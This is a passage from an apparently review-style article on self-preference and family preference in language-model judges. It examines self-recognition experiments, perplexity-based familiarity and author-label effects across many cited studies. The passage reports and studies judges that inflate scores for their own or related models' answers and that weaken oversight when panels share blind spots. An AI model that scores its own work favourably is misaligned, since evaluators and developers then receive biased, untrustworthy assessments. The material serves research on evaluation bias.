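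Family preference did not cause all of those changes. Any change of judges alters some verdicts, and removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them. A panel made up only of Qwen judges disagreed with the balanced one on 22.1% of comparisons, and a panel of Gemma judges on 58.3%. Most of the Gemma disagreement comes from position bias rather than favouritism, since the researchers estimate that the Gemma judge chose the first answer about 88% of the time.

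### A nine-point gap in the League of LLMs

Studies still commonly compare a judge's scores for answers from its own developer's models with its scores for other answers. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models write questions for one another, answer them and grade the answers, with no model grading its own. On programming tasks, scored out of 100, the three OpenAI judges (GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o1) gave answers from OpenAI models an average of 79.94 and other answers 70.94. The two DeepSeek judges (R1 and V3) gave answers from DeepSeek models an average of 68.77 and other answers 67.92. Guo and colleagues report that the OpenAI gap is statistically significant and see no notable gap for DeepSeek. They acknowledge that OpenAI's answers may have scored higher simply because its models are strong.

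Their averages make it possible to estimate how strong. They report the mean score that each model received from all seven of its graders. The three OpenAI models averaged 77.50. Two of each model's seven graders were OpenAI models, which gave 79.94, so the other five must have given 76.52:

(7 × 77.50 − 2 × 79.94) ÷ 5 = 76.52

By the same subtraction, outside judges gave the remaining answers 69.48. They therefore also put the OpenAI answers ahead, by 7.0 points, which leaves an excess of about 2.0 of the original 9.0 points.

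| Judges | Own family's answers | Other answers | Gap | Gap according to outside judges | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.94 | 70.94 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 68.77 | 67.92 | 0.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 |

The DeepSeek judges have a slightly larger excess than the OpenAI judges, although they seemed neutral. Outsiders rated the DeepSeek answers 1.8 points below the rest, while the DeepSeek judges rated them 0.8 above. The DeepSeek judges marked everyone harshly, and even the score they gave their own family was lower than the 73.21 that outsiders gave it.

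These estimates come from published averages and have no error bars. The DeepSeek figure rests on only 70 scores within the family, and the researchers' significance test applies to the raw gap, so neither excess is clearly different from zero. The calculation shows that most of the nine points probably reflect quality, but it cannot establish that the two families favour themselves. The tasks were also programming problems for which the judge had a reference solution, which leaves less room for favouritism than a question about a family secret would.

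### Studies that find little or nothing

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) found only minor family preferences in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, which used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judges to compare feedback on short stories. Some of the feedback came from smaller models in the same three families, including some with further training for the task. The researchers reduced the preferences further by taking a majority vote.

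This seems to contradict the panel study, which used judges from the same three families, but the two results may be compatible. A lift of three to eight points matters little when the systems being compared are far apart, as many of these were. The further training may also have moved the feedback models away from their family's usual way of writing. And a judge's choice counted only if it was the same in both orders, which hides some favouritism as well as position bias. Still, story feedback is fairly subjective, so the result is evidence against family preference always being large when there is no answer key.

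In a second case, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, asked four models to explain how parts of small neural networks work. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the explanations, including their own. The overall comparison held up under each judge separately, but this is weak evidence of neutrality. On the question of what a whole network does, the models scored 83%, 75%, 63% and 25%, so even a seven-point bonus for one of them would not have changed the order.

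Like many studies that report no problem, Khan and colleagues' study was not designed to measure favouritism. A stable ranking shows that the bias did not change that ranking. It is weak evidence of what would happen with two models of nearly equal quality, and no evidence of how the judges would treat answers that people disagree about.

### Relatives that a family name does not reveal

So far "family" has meant a shared developer, but a judge cannot favour a developer's name if it isn't shown that name. If the preference comes from a trait that related models share, it should also appear between models that share that trait but come from different developers.

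Some evidence of family preference comes from models that judge image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that accept both images and text write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. The same 12 models then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores. To separate preference from quality, the researchers rescaled each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread, then did the same with the scores that each caption writer received. A positive result means that a judge rated a writer higher than the other judges did, after allowing for how generous the judge was and how widely its scores varied.

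All 12 models favoured their own captions. Four of them contain a Qwen language model, though not all four come from Qwen's developer. These four tended to favour one another. Nine of the 12 ratings they gave each other were positive, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four. This is suggestive, but the count doesn't measure how large the preferences were.

A possible cause is clearer for the LLaVA models. LLaVA-1.5 rated two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above what the other judges' scores would predict. LLaVA-NeXT reuses the part of LLaVA-1.5 that connects image processing to the language model, along with some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision's developers trained it partly on image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model. Koyama and colleagues think this inheritance explains the preference, but they did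 not test this by removing the shared parts. They also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers. They could not explain it because OpenAI does not disclose what it trained GPT-4o on.

Inheritance through training data is called preference leakage, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies it directly. Developers often train one model, the student, on examples written by another, the generator. A judge related to the generator may favour the student's answers, even though it has no direct connection to the student. Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between generator and judge. They can be the same model, one can have inherited from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

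Suppose a developer trains a Llama model on 10,000 answers written by Qwen2.5-72B. If Qwen2.5-72B then judges the Llama model, the judge is the same model that generated the training answers. If the judge is a third model that learned from Qwen2.5-72B's outputs, its relationship to the generator is inheritance, and if the judge is Qwen2.5-7B, the relationship is family. In all three cases, an evaluator who checks only the names of the judge and the Llama model will see no connection.

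Across several models and benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that judges favoured the student models they were related to. They describe the problem as widespread and harder to detect than previously identified biases. It can also distort measurements of family preference. In a regression like that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, a Llama student trained on Qwen's output would count as unrelated to a Qwen judge. Any extra credit the judge gave that student would raise the baseline and make Qwen's preference for its own family look smaller than it is.

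Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models by their behaviour rather than by their developer or training data. They found, as Awuni and colleagues summarise it, that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them, meaning models that tend to make the same mistakes. A judge tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. Self-preference is then the extreme case, since no model is more similar to a judge than the judge itself. Family preference would follow too, since models in the same family are probably more alike than average.

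A panel with one judge from each of three developers, none of which built the respondent, may still be unfair. If the judges learned from overlapping data and make the same mistakes, they may favour the same respondent, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The lift in the panel study would not detect this, because it measures only how far a family's own judge differs from the others. A preference that all four judges shared would count as the family's strength.

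An evaluator can measure how similar two models are by counting how often they give the same wrong answer, but only on questions that have wrong answers, such as arithmetic or factual ones. This method does not work for the father's secret, because neither putting the promise first nor putting the siblings first is an error. Similarity on factual questions may not carry over to such cases, because two models that get the same sums wrong may still weigh a promise differently.

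## Self-recognition: whether judges know their own text

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge saw answers without names attached, so a judge that favoured its own answers must have been reacting to something in the text. One proposal is that it recognises the text as its own. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. The term does not imply self-awareness, and a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

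Suppose again that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Answer A about the father's secret and GPT-5 wrote Answer B. An evaluator can show Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answers and ask which one it wrote, where a random guess is right half the time. The evaluator can also show it only Answer A and ask whether it wrote that answer, which is harder because the model has nothing to compare A with. Or the evaluator can show it Answer A with a list of ten models and ask which one wrote it, where a random guess is right 10% of the time.

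In all three tests, the model reads the text afresh. Lindsey (2026) studied a different ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Some Claude models could tell that a researcher had inserted a word into their reply, because the word did not fit their internal states from just before it. A judge has no such states to draw on when the answer was written in another conversation.

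### The argument from news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argue in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that self-recognition causes self-preference. They base this on three claims: models can recognise their own text, models that recognise it better also prefer it more, and training a model to recognise its own text increases its preference for that text.

Researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries by people. Each judge then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. The researchers asked which summary it had written and, separately, which it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the judge gave to its own summary. This average is called the recognition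 score for the authorship question and the preference score for the quality question. Guessing would produce a score of 0.5.

GPT-4 had recognition scores of 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505, so the evidence that models recognise their own text comes mostly from GPT-4. All three were best at telling their summaries from human-written ones, the only distinction Llama 2 could make. When the judges saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance, and it tended not to identify any summary as its own, even those it had written. Panickssery and colleagues also mention an earlier test with short fables in which GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

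The preference scores followed a similar pattern, at 0.705 and 0.912 for GPT-4, 0.582 and 0.431 for GPT-3.5, and 0.511 and 0.505 for Llama 2. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4 may have written the best summaries. The researchers did not have people rate the summaries. They point instead to pairs of models whose preference scores add up to more than 1. If one model gives its own summaries 0.8 against another model's, and the other gives its own 0.4 against the first's, there must be some articles on which both favour their own summary, and at least one of them must be wrong.

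### What the training changed

To test the third premise, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. They also trained other copies as controls. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

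| Training given to GPT-3.5 | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Pick its own summary (XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Pick its own summary (CNN) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick the more readable summary (CNN) | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
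| Pick the summary with more vowels (CNN) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Recognition training raised both scores, even on the dataset the model had not trained on. The control models fell on the same straight line, which the researchers take as a sign that training in general did not create the link.

The controls also suggest that recognition and preference may rise and fall together even if neither causes the other. A model trained to pick the longer summary learned nothing about its own writing, yet its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 0.481 to 0.169 and its preference score from 0.431 to 0.188. It probably kept picking the longer summary whichever question it was asked. The two prompts were nearly identical, and both asked for only "1" or "2" in reply, so training on one question of this kind may change the answers to all of them.

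The results for Llama 2 are weaker. Panickssery and colleagues write that both models passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's published recognition scores on the dataset it was trained on are 0.454 for XSUM and 0.592 for CNN/DailyMail.

They also considered whether the causation could run the other way, with a model recognising its summaries because they are better. They checked whether recognition training had improved the models' summaries and found that it had not, as judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones. However, GPT-4 may still have recognised its summaries by their quality from the start.

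The researchers say their experiments support the causal hypothesis without fully validating it. They accept that a model might recognise itself by a simple feature such as wordiness, and they would count that as recognition rather than a rival explanation. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a judge that merely likes wordy answers would behave the same way.

### Choosing the best answer

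Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested whether models recognise themselves or just pick the better answer. They had ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, write "security questions" meant to reveal whether the respondent was the same model. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or developer. Each model then had to find its own answer among two, three or five.

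To compare these formats, the researchers assume that each answer gets a score from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for other models' answers and X for the model's own, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. With two answers, the probability that it picks its own is

P = Φ(X ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with no ability to recognise its answer has X = 0 and is right 50% of the time. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, so its X was about 1.7. GPT-3.5 chose its own answer over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, which gives an X of about −0.7.

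A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score near 50%, so the negative value shows that GPT-3.5 could tell them apart but usually claimed the stronger model's answer. Similarly, among the other models, weaker ones claimed the answers of stronger ones, and stronger ones claimed their own. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked each model which answer it preferred instead of which it had written.

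Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models treated "which did you write?" as "which is best?". They suggest this comes from preference training, in which developers reward a model for the kind of answer people like, so that any good answer resembles what the model was trained to produce. If they are right, recognition and preference are correlated because the answers to both questions reflect perceived quality. A strong model would then do well on a recognition test by picking the best answer, even if it cannot recognize its own writing.

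Quality did not fully explain the models' choices, as Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus picked their own answers more often when these opened with a recognisable preamble or a polite refusal. With answers of at most 100 words, Claude 3 Opus was right 82% of the time when there was a preamble and 62% when there was neither a preamble nor a refusal. Some models exceeded 90% accuracy on a few questions, but no more than five models exceeded 70% on any single question.

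Davidson and colleagues also found no general self-preference. They suggest that their results may differ from those of Panickssery and colleagues because that study used short, structured summaries, fewer models or different model versions.

### Naming the author

A model can seem to recognise its own text by picking the better of two answers, but this strategy is less useful when it sees only one text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model then read all the texts one by one and said whether it had written each one and, in a separate test, which of the ten models had.

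On the yes-or-no question, a model that always said "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none beat 90%. This doesn't quite show that they could not recognise their texts. A model that claimed half of its own texts and only a fifth of the others would clearly have some ability, but its accuracy would be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 77%

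Naming the author is a better test because a model that always gives the same answer is right only 10% of the time. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time on both short and long texts, no better than guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, though these models had written 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts.

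Some models' explanations suggest that they were reasoning from reputation. They linked good writing with GPT and Claude, and in one case GPT-5 ruled itself out because it claimed GPT-5 did not exist yet. Most models could match model names to their families, so unfamiliar names don't explain the result.

A model's internal states can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, asked three small models, including Qwen3-8B, whether they had written a given text, and their average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. Yet the models' internal states differed between their own texts and other texts. By comparing these states with labelled examples and editing them, the researchers raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%. A failed recognition test therefore doesn't prove that authorship has no influence on a judge's scores.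 But the researchers supplied the labels, and two sets of texts in different styles would probably produce different internal states regardless of who wrote them.

### An assistant's voice inside Llama 3

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, examined the model's internals to see how it makes these decisions. Given pairs of texts, the model could at first tell its own from one written by a person or another model. Its texts were often longer, though, and when the researchers cut all texts to the same length, it mostly could no longer tell its own from those of other models. It could still tell its own from human ones, but this is of little use to a judge that compares models.

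The chat model's use of length may still have reflected real knowledge of its own writing. The base model, which had no chat training, also used length but wrongly guessed that its own texts were the shorter ones. The chat model guessed correctly, and the researchers think it learned during chat training what its answers look like.

They then recorded the model's internal states when it correctly claimed its own texts and when it correctly denied writing human ones. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, which is a pattern of activity in the model. Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing almost any text. Removing the direction altogether lowered the rate of authorship claims from about 50% to under 30%. They could also change which of two texts the model claimed by adding the direction only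 while it read one of them.

This is good evidence that the direction helps produce the claim "I wrote this". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or technical ones had the opposite effect, so it may represent something like "this sounds like a chat assistant". The experiments also tested claims of authorship, not ratings of quality, so they do not show that a judge uses the direction when scoring answers.

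*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries in different roles. In its normal assistant role, the model identified its own summaries as its own work with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed human ones. It also claimed summaries by the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. For summaries it had written in other roles, the probability ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate.

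The same model had written the pirate's summaries, so it was recognising a voice and not authorship. G. calls this "Assistant-recognition". When the model took on one of 22 roles as a reader, it claimed that role's text as its own with an average probability of 0.78, but it sometimes mistook another role's text for its own. As a pirate, it claimed a dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with 0.30. The results come from one model and about 30 summaries per role, but they fit the finding about cheerful texts.

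The distinction matters for judges because most chat models are trained to be helpful assistants. If Answer A and Answer B about the father's secret both sound like an assistant, a judge that recognises only this voice could identify either one as its own.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

An evaluator can label an answer with a model's name so that the judge doesn't need to recognize its own text. If the label is false, the evaluator can also separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

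Panickssery and colleagues added such labels to their pairs of summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score was 0.705 without labels, 0.73 with correct ones and 0.32 with swapped ones. GPT-3.5's score was 0.61 with correct labels and 0.46 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.94 to 0.89. Which summary had which label made little difference to Llama 2's score, but on XSUM the score rose from 0.511 without labels to 0.82 with correct ones and 0.83 with swapped ones. It is unclear why labels of either kind raised it.

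These labels named real models, so a judge could be reacting to a model's reputation rather than to its own name. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote blog posts for the same ten titles, one per title. Each model then chose the best of the three posts for each title, with no labels, true labels or false labels. Without labels, each model chose its own post 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

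With true labels, Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time, but Gemini chose its own only 11.3% of the time. When the researchers labelled Gemini's posts as Claude's, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time, so an author label can also work against self-preference. The study is small. It used ten titles, so a figure such as 11.3% must come from repeated runs or some other averaging that the description of the method does not mention.

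*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* uses a test that removes reputation and writing style as cues to authorship. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections on four scales from 1 to 7. The models wrote none of the sentences, but each had typical choices, and a simple program that compared selections identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

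When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, a gap of 0.18 remained. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selection the same scores. An analysis of all ten judges that let the effect differ between them also found no significant self-preference. So a program could detect signs of authorship in the selections, but the judges did not reward them.

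The researchers then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model, and labelled each either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selections averaged about 4.9 with the self-label and about 4.5 with the other label. Their true source changed the average by no more than 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label. Compared with the unlabelled round, the self-label raised scores and the other label lowered them.

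The instruction named no model, which rules out reputation as the cause, although calling something "your own" may also prompt the judge to defend it. The task had no answer key, so it is closer to the case of the father's secret than arithmetic is, but choosing ingredients for a story involves taste rather than competing values.

### Whether favouritism needs recognition

For self-recognition to cause self-preference, a judge must work out from the text that an answer is its own, and that belief must raise the score it gives. The label experiments support the second step, apart from cases like Gemini's, where a model's own name lowered the score. The evidence for the first step is much weaker. GPT-4 had the clearest success at recognizing its own text, but that result could reflect a preference for good summaries, and the ten models tested in 2025 could not name the author of a text.

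A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them, because they are predictable to it, because it favours their style, or because two copies of a model tend to agree. Panickssery and colleagues suggest separating recognition from these causes by paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears. The result would still be ambiguous, because a paraphrase also changes the style.

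Self-recognition could produce family preference if a judge mistook a relative's text for its own, and there is some evidence for this. Davidson and colleagues found that answers from the same family were usually close together in a numerical comparison of the texts, with Claude 3 Opus as the exception. When GPT-4 judged single XSUM summaries in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, its recognition score was 0.526 against GPT-3.5, 0.561 against Claude 2, 0.638 against Llama 2 and 0.71 against people, so it had the most trouble telling its own summaries from its relative's. But when it judged the summaries in pairs, it was no better at telling its own from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's.

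A judge that claims every text as its own, as GPT-4.1 did, would not show family preference, because it would give unrelated models the same bonus. A judge is also unlikely to favour relatives by identifying their developer, since the models that Bai and colleagues tested attributed nearly every text to GPT or Claude. If that tendency affected scores, it would help GPT and Claude answers under every judge, and the panel method of Awuni and colleagues would attribute the higher scores to those families' strength. It could not explain the 7.6-point lift that Qwen answers received from a Qwen judge.

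## Familiarity: whether judges favour text they find predictable

A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them if it prefers text that is predictable to it. When a language model reads or writes, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An evaluator can therefore give a judge any finished answer and record the probability the judge assigns to each token in the answer.

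Suppose a judge reads the advice "Keep your promise" and gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.04, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.008, and the cube root of that, 0.2, is the probability of a typical token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this typical probability, which here is 5. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

The judge might give the three words of "Honour your word" probabilities of 0.002, 0.4 and 0.08, for a typical probability of 0.04 and a perplexity of 25. Both phrases give the same advice, but the second has a much higher perplexity for this judge. The order might be reversed for another judge, because perplexity depends on the judge as well as the text.

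Perplexity can be misleadingly high for very short texts, because the first tokens of any text are hard to guess. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that one model-written story, consisting only of the word "Silence", had a perplexity of about 490 when measured without its writing prompt. They fixed this by putting the prompt before every story and calculating perplexity over only the story's tokens.

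The familiarity hypothesis is that judges favour text they find predictable, which is text with low perplexity. A judge usually finds its own answers the most predictable, because it wrote them by picking tokens it considered probable, so it would favour them even without knowing whose they were. Related models assign similar probabilities, so it would favour their answers too, but less. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that judges of summaries prefer low-perplexity text and called this familiarity bias. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the same tendency by subtracting human scores from the judge's scores and correlating the difference with the text's probability. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B both overrated probable text in two tasks, describing data in words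 and correcting grammar.

### Predictable answers and human votes

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, linked this tendency to self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared answers from two models. Eight of those models served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and six open models from 2023, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their measure of self-preference is

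P(judge agrees with people | people preferred its answer) − P(judge agrees with people | people preferred the rival's)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. People preferred the rival's answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42.4%. GPT-4's score, the difference between these two rates, was 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also favoured their own answers, while three of the smaller models had slightly negative scores.

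Mistaken votes can inflate this score for a strong model. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and voters pick the worse answer one time in ten. GPT-4 then gets 855 deserved votes and 5 undeserved ones, while its rivals get 45 deserved and 95 undeserved. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 855 of the 860 votes for GPT-4 but only 45 of the 140 against it, and would score 0.67. The same errors push a weak model's score below zero.

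The perplexity analysis doesn't depend on this score. For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other. They grouped the pairs by that difference and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six open judges (both Vicuna models, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

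Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. For all of the judges, their own answers were also more predictable on average. The researchers concluded that self-preference may simply be a preference for familiar text.

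This result is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it does not cover GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score. Wataoka and colleagues had no access to perplexity values for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they left both out of the perplexity analysis. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges, which also favoured predictable answers more than people did, but the dataset had no human verdicts on those models' own answers. For GPT-4, they suggested a different explanation, that a capable judge may reward answers that follow its own policies when two answers are about equally good. In their example, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked to list blue items. GPT-4 first said that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

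The oasst-pythia-12b judge also fits the hypothesis poorly. It overrated predictable text, and its own answers were more predictable to it, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Mistaken votes might explain this, since the judge was probably one of the weaker models.

### Twice as probable per token

Awuni and colleagues tested whether familiarity could explain the family preference in their four-family panel. They recorded the probability each judge gave to the tokens of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token had a probability of about 50% in the first group and 25% in the second (perplexities of about 2 and 4).

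They then added this difference to a regression that already controlled for quality, style similarity and length. The coefficient for sharing a family with the judge fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so sharing a family multiplied an answer's odds of support by 1.12 instead of 1.35. The remaining effect was statistically significant (p = 0.006), so predictability as they measured it did not explain all of the family preference.

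Awuni and colleagues reject reading the 61% as the share of family preference that familiarity causes. One reason is that in a regression on odds, a coefficient can change when the researcher adds another variable, even if that variable has nothing to do with family. Suppose that on half of the prompts an unrelated answer wins 10% of the time and a related one 25%, and that on the other half the figures are 50% and 75%. Sharing a family triples the odds of winning in each half. If the researcher ignores the difference between the halves, the average win rates are 30% and 50%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 2.3.

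In this example, adding the missing variable makes the family effect look larger, so the technical problem probably did not produce the 61% drop. A more serious worry is that predictability and family preference have a common cause. If two Qwen models learned from similar examples, a Qwen judge might find another Qwen model's answers predictable and also like them for their structure or advice. Predictability would then correlate with family preference without causing any of it. Familiar text may also be better in ways the judge is right to value.

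The regression could also underestimate the effect of predictability. The researchers used only the first 400 characters of each answer, perhaps 70 words, and the opening may be a poor guide to how predictable the whole answer is.

Familiarity can produce family preference only if it differs between judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much of it is shared, using two families of 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B). They compared the stories each family wrote before and after its training as an assistant. The stories written after training were less surprising per token to a base model from the other family, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Part of the familiarity therefore came from a general assistant style. Using a trained model from each family, they estimated that the family-specific part accounted for most of the change in OLMo-2 but a little under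 half in Zephyr.

### Perplexity, length and recognition in rubric grading

Pombal and colleagues tested the same hypothesis in rubric grading. They took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when the judge finds all the answers equally predictable.

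The table shows the ratio for three benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), HealthBench (medical conversations) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The length figures cover all 12 judges, and the other figures cover nine open-weight judges, including Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 models.

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter of answers | Judge claims its own answer | Judge does not claim its own answer | Judge's shortest quarter | Judge's longest quarter |
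|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 5.32 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference is more closely associated with recognition and length than with perplexity. The code results support this, since judges still favoured their own code among the most predictable answers, and much more so when they claimed the code as theirs and when it was long. On the other two benchmarks, the ratio in the most predictable quarter is close to 1, as the hypothesis predicts, though several of the nine judges already showed little self-preference on HealthBench. The less predictable quarters are of little use because a judge's own answers rarely fall there.

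The recognition figures are also hard to interpret, because a judge may label code as its own when it rates that code as correct, much as the models Davidson and colleagues tested labelled the best answers as their own.

The grading format could explain why this study conflicts with the other two. When a judge compares two similar answers, a slight preference for familiar wording can decide the result, but it has less influence when the judge checks whether an answer contains a comma. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison. But pairwise judges also respond to things other than predictability. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in different languages, and the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference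 in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

Differences between the judge models are a less likely explanation, though nobody has tested the same judges with all three methods. Wataoka and colleagues mostly used small models from 2023, but the panel study found a strong link between likelihood and judgements in models from 2024. None of the three studies measured perplexity for closed judges such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

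The measures probably explain more of the difference. Wataoka and colleagues tested whether judges overrate predictable text compared with human votes, the panel study measured how far a coefficient moves, and Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears at equal perplexity. The three results are compatible if predictability accounts for part of the effect and the rest depends on the task. Code may be the exception because judges tend to overlook their own programming mistakes, however predictable the text is.

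### Changing predictability without changing quality

To settle whether judges favour text they find predictable, an experiment would need to give two judges the same two versions of an answer, equally good and equally long, with each judge finding a different version more predictable. If each judge prefers the version it finds more predictable, a difference in quality cannot be the reason. Awuni and colleagues note that their own study lacks the central step, which is varying predictability while holding quality fixed.

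Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs by having Zephyr write short stories. They first asked it for stories to which it would give a probability under 10%, but the results were no less predictable. They then raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs but also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read four of the less predictable ones, and two had breaks in logic.

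The two researchers rated the stories without knowing which in each pair was more predictable, and they preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might be right about which story is better. The pairs failed a quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers did not show them to any judge.

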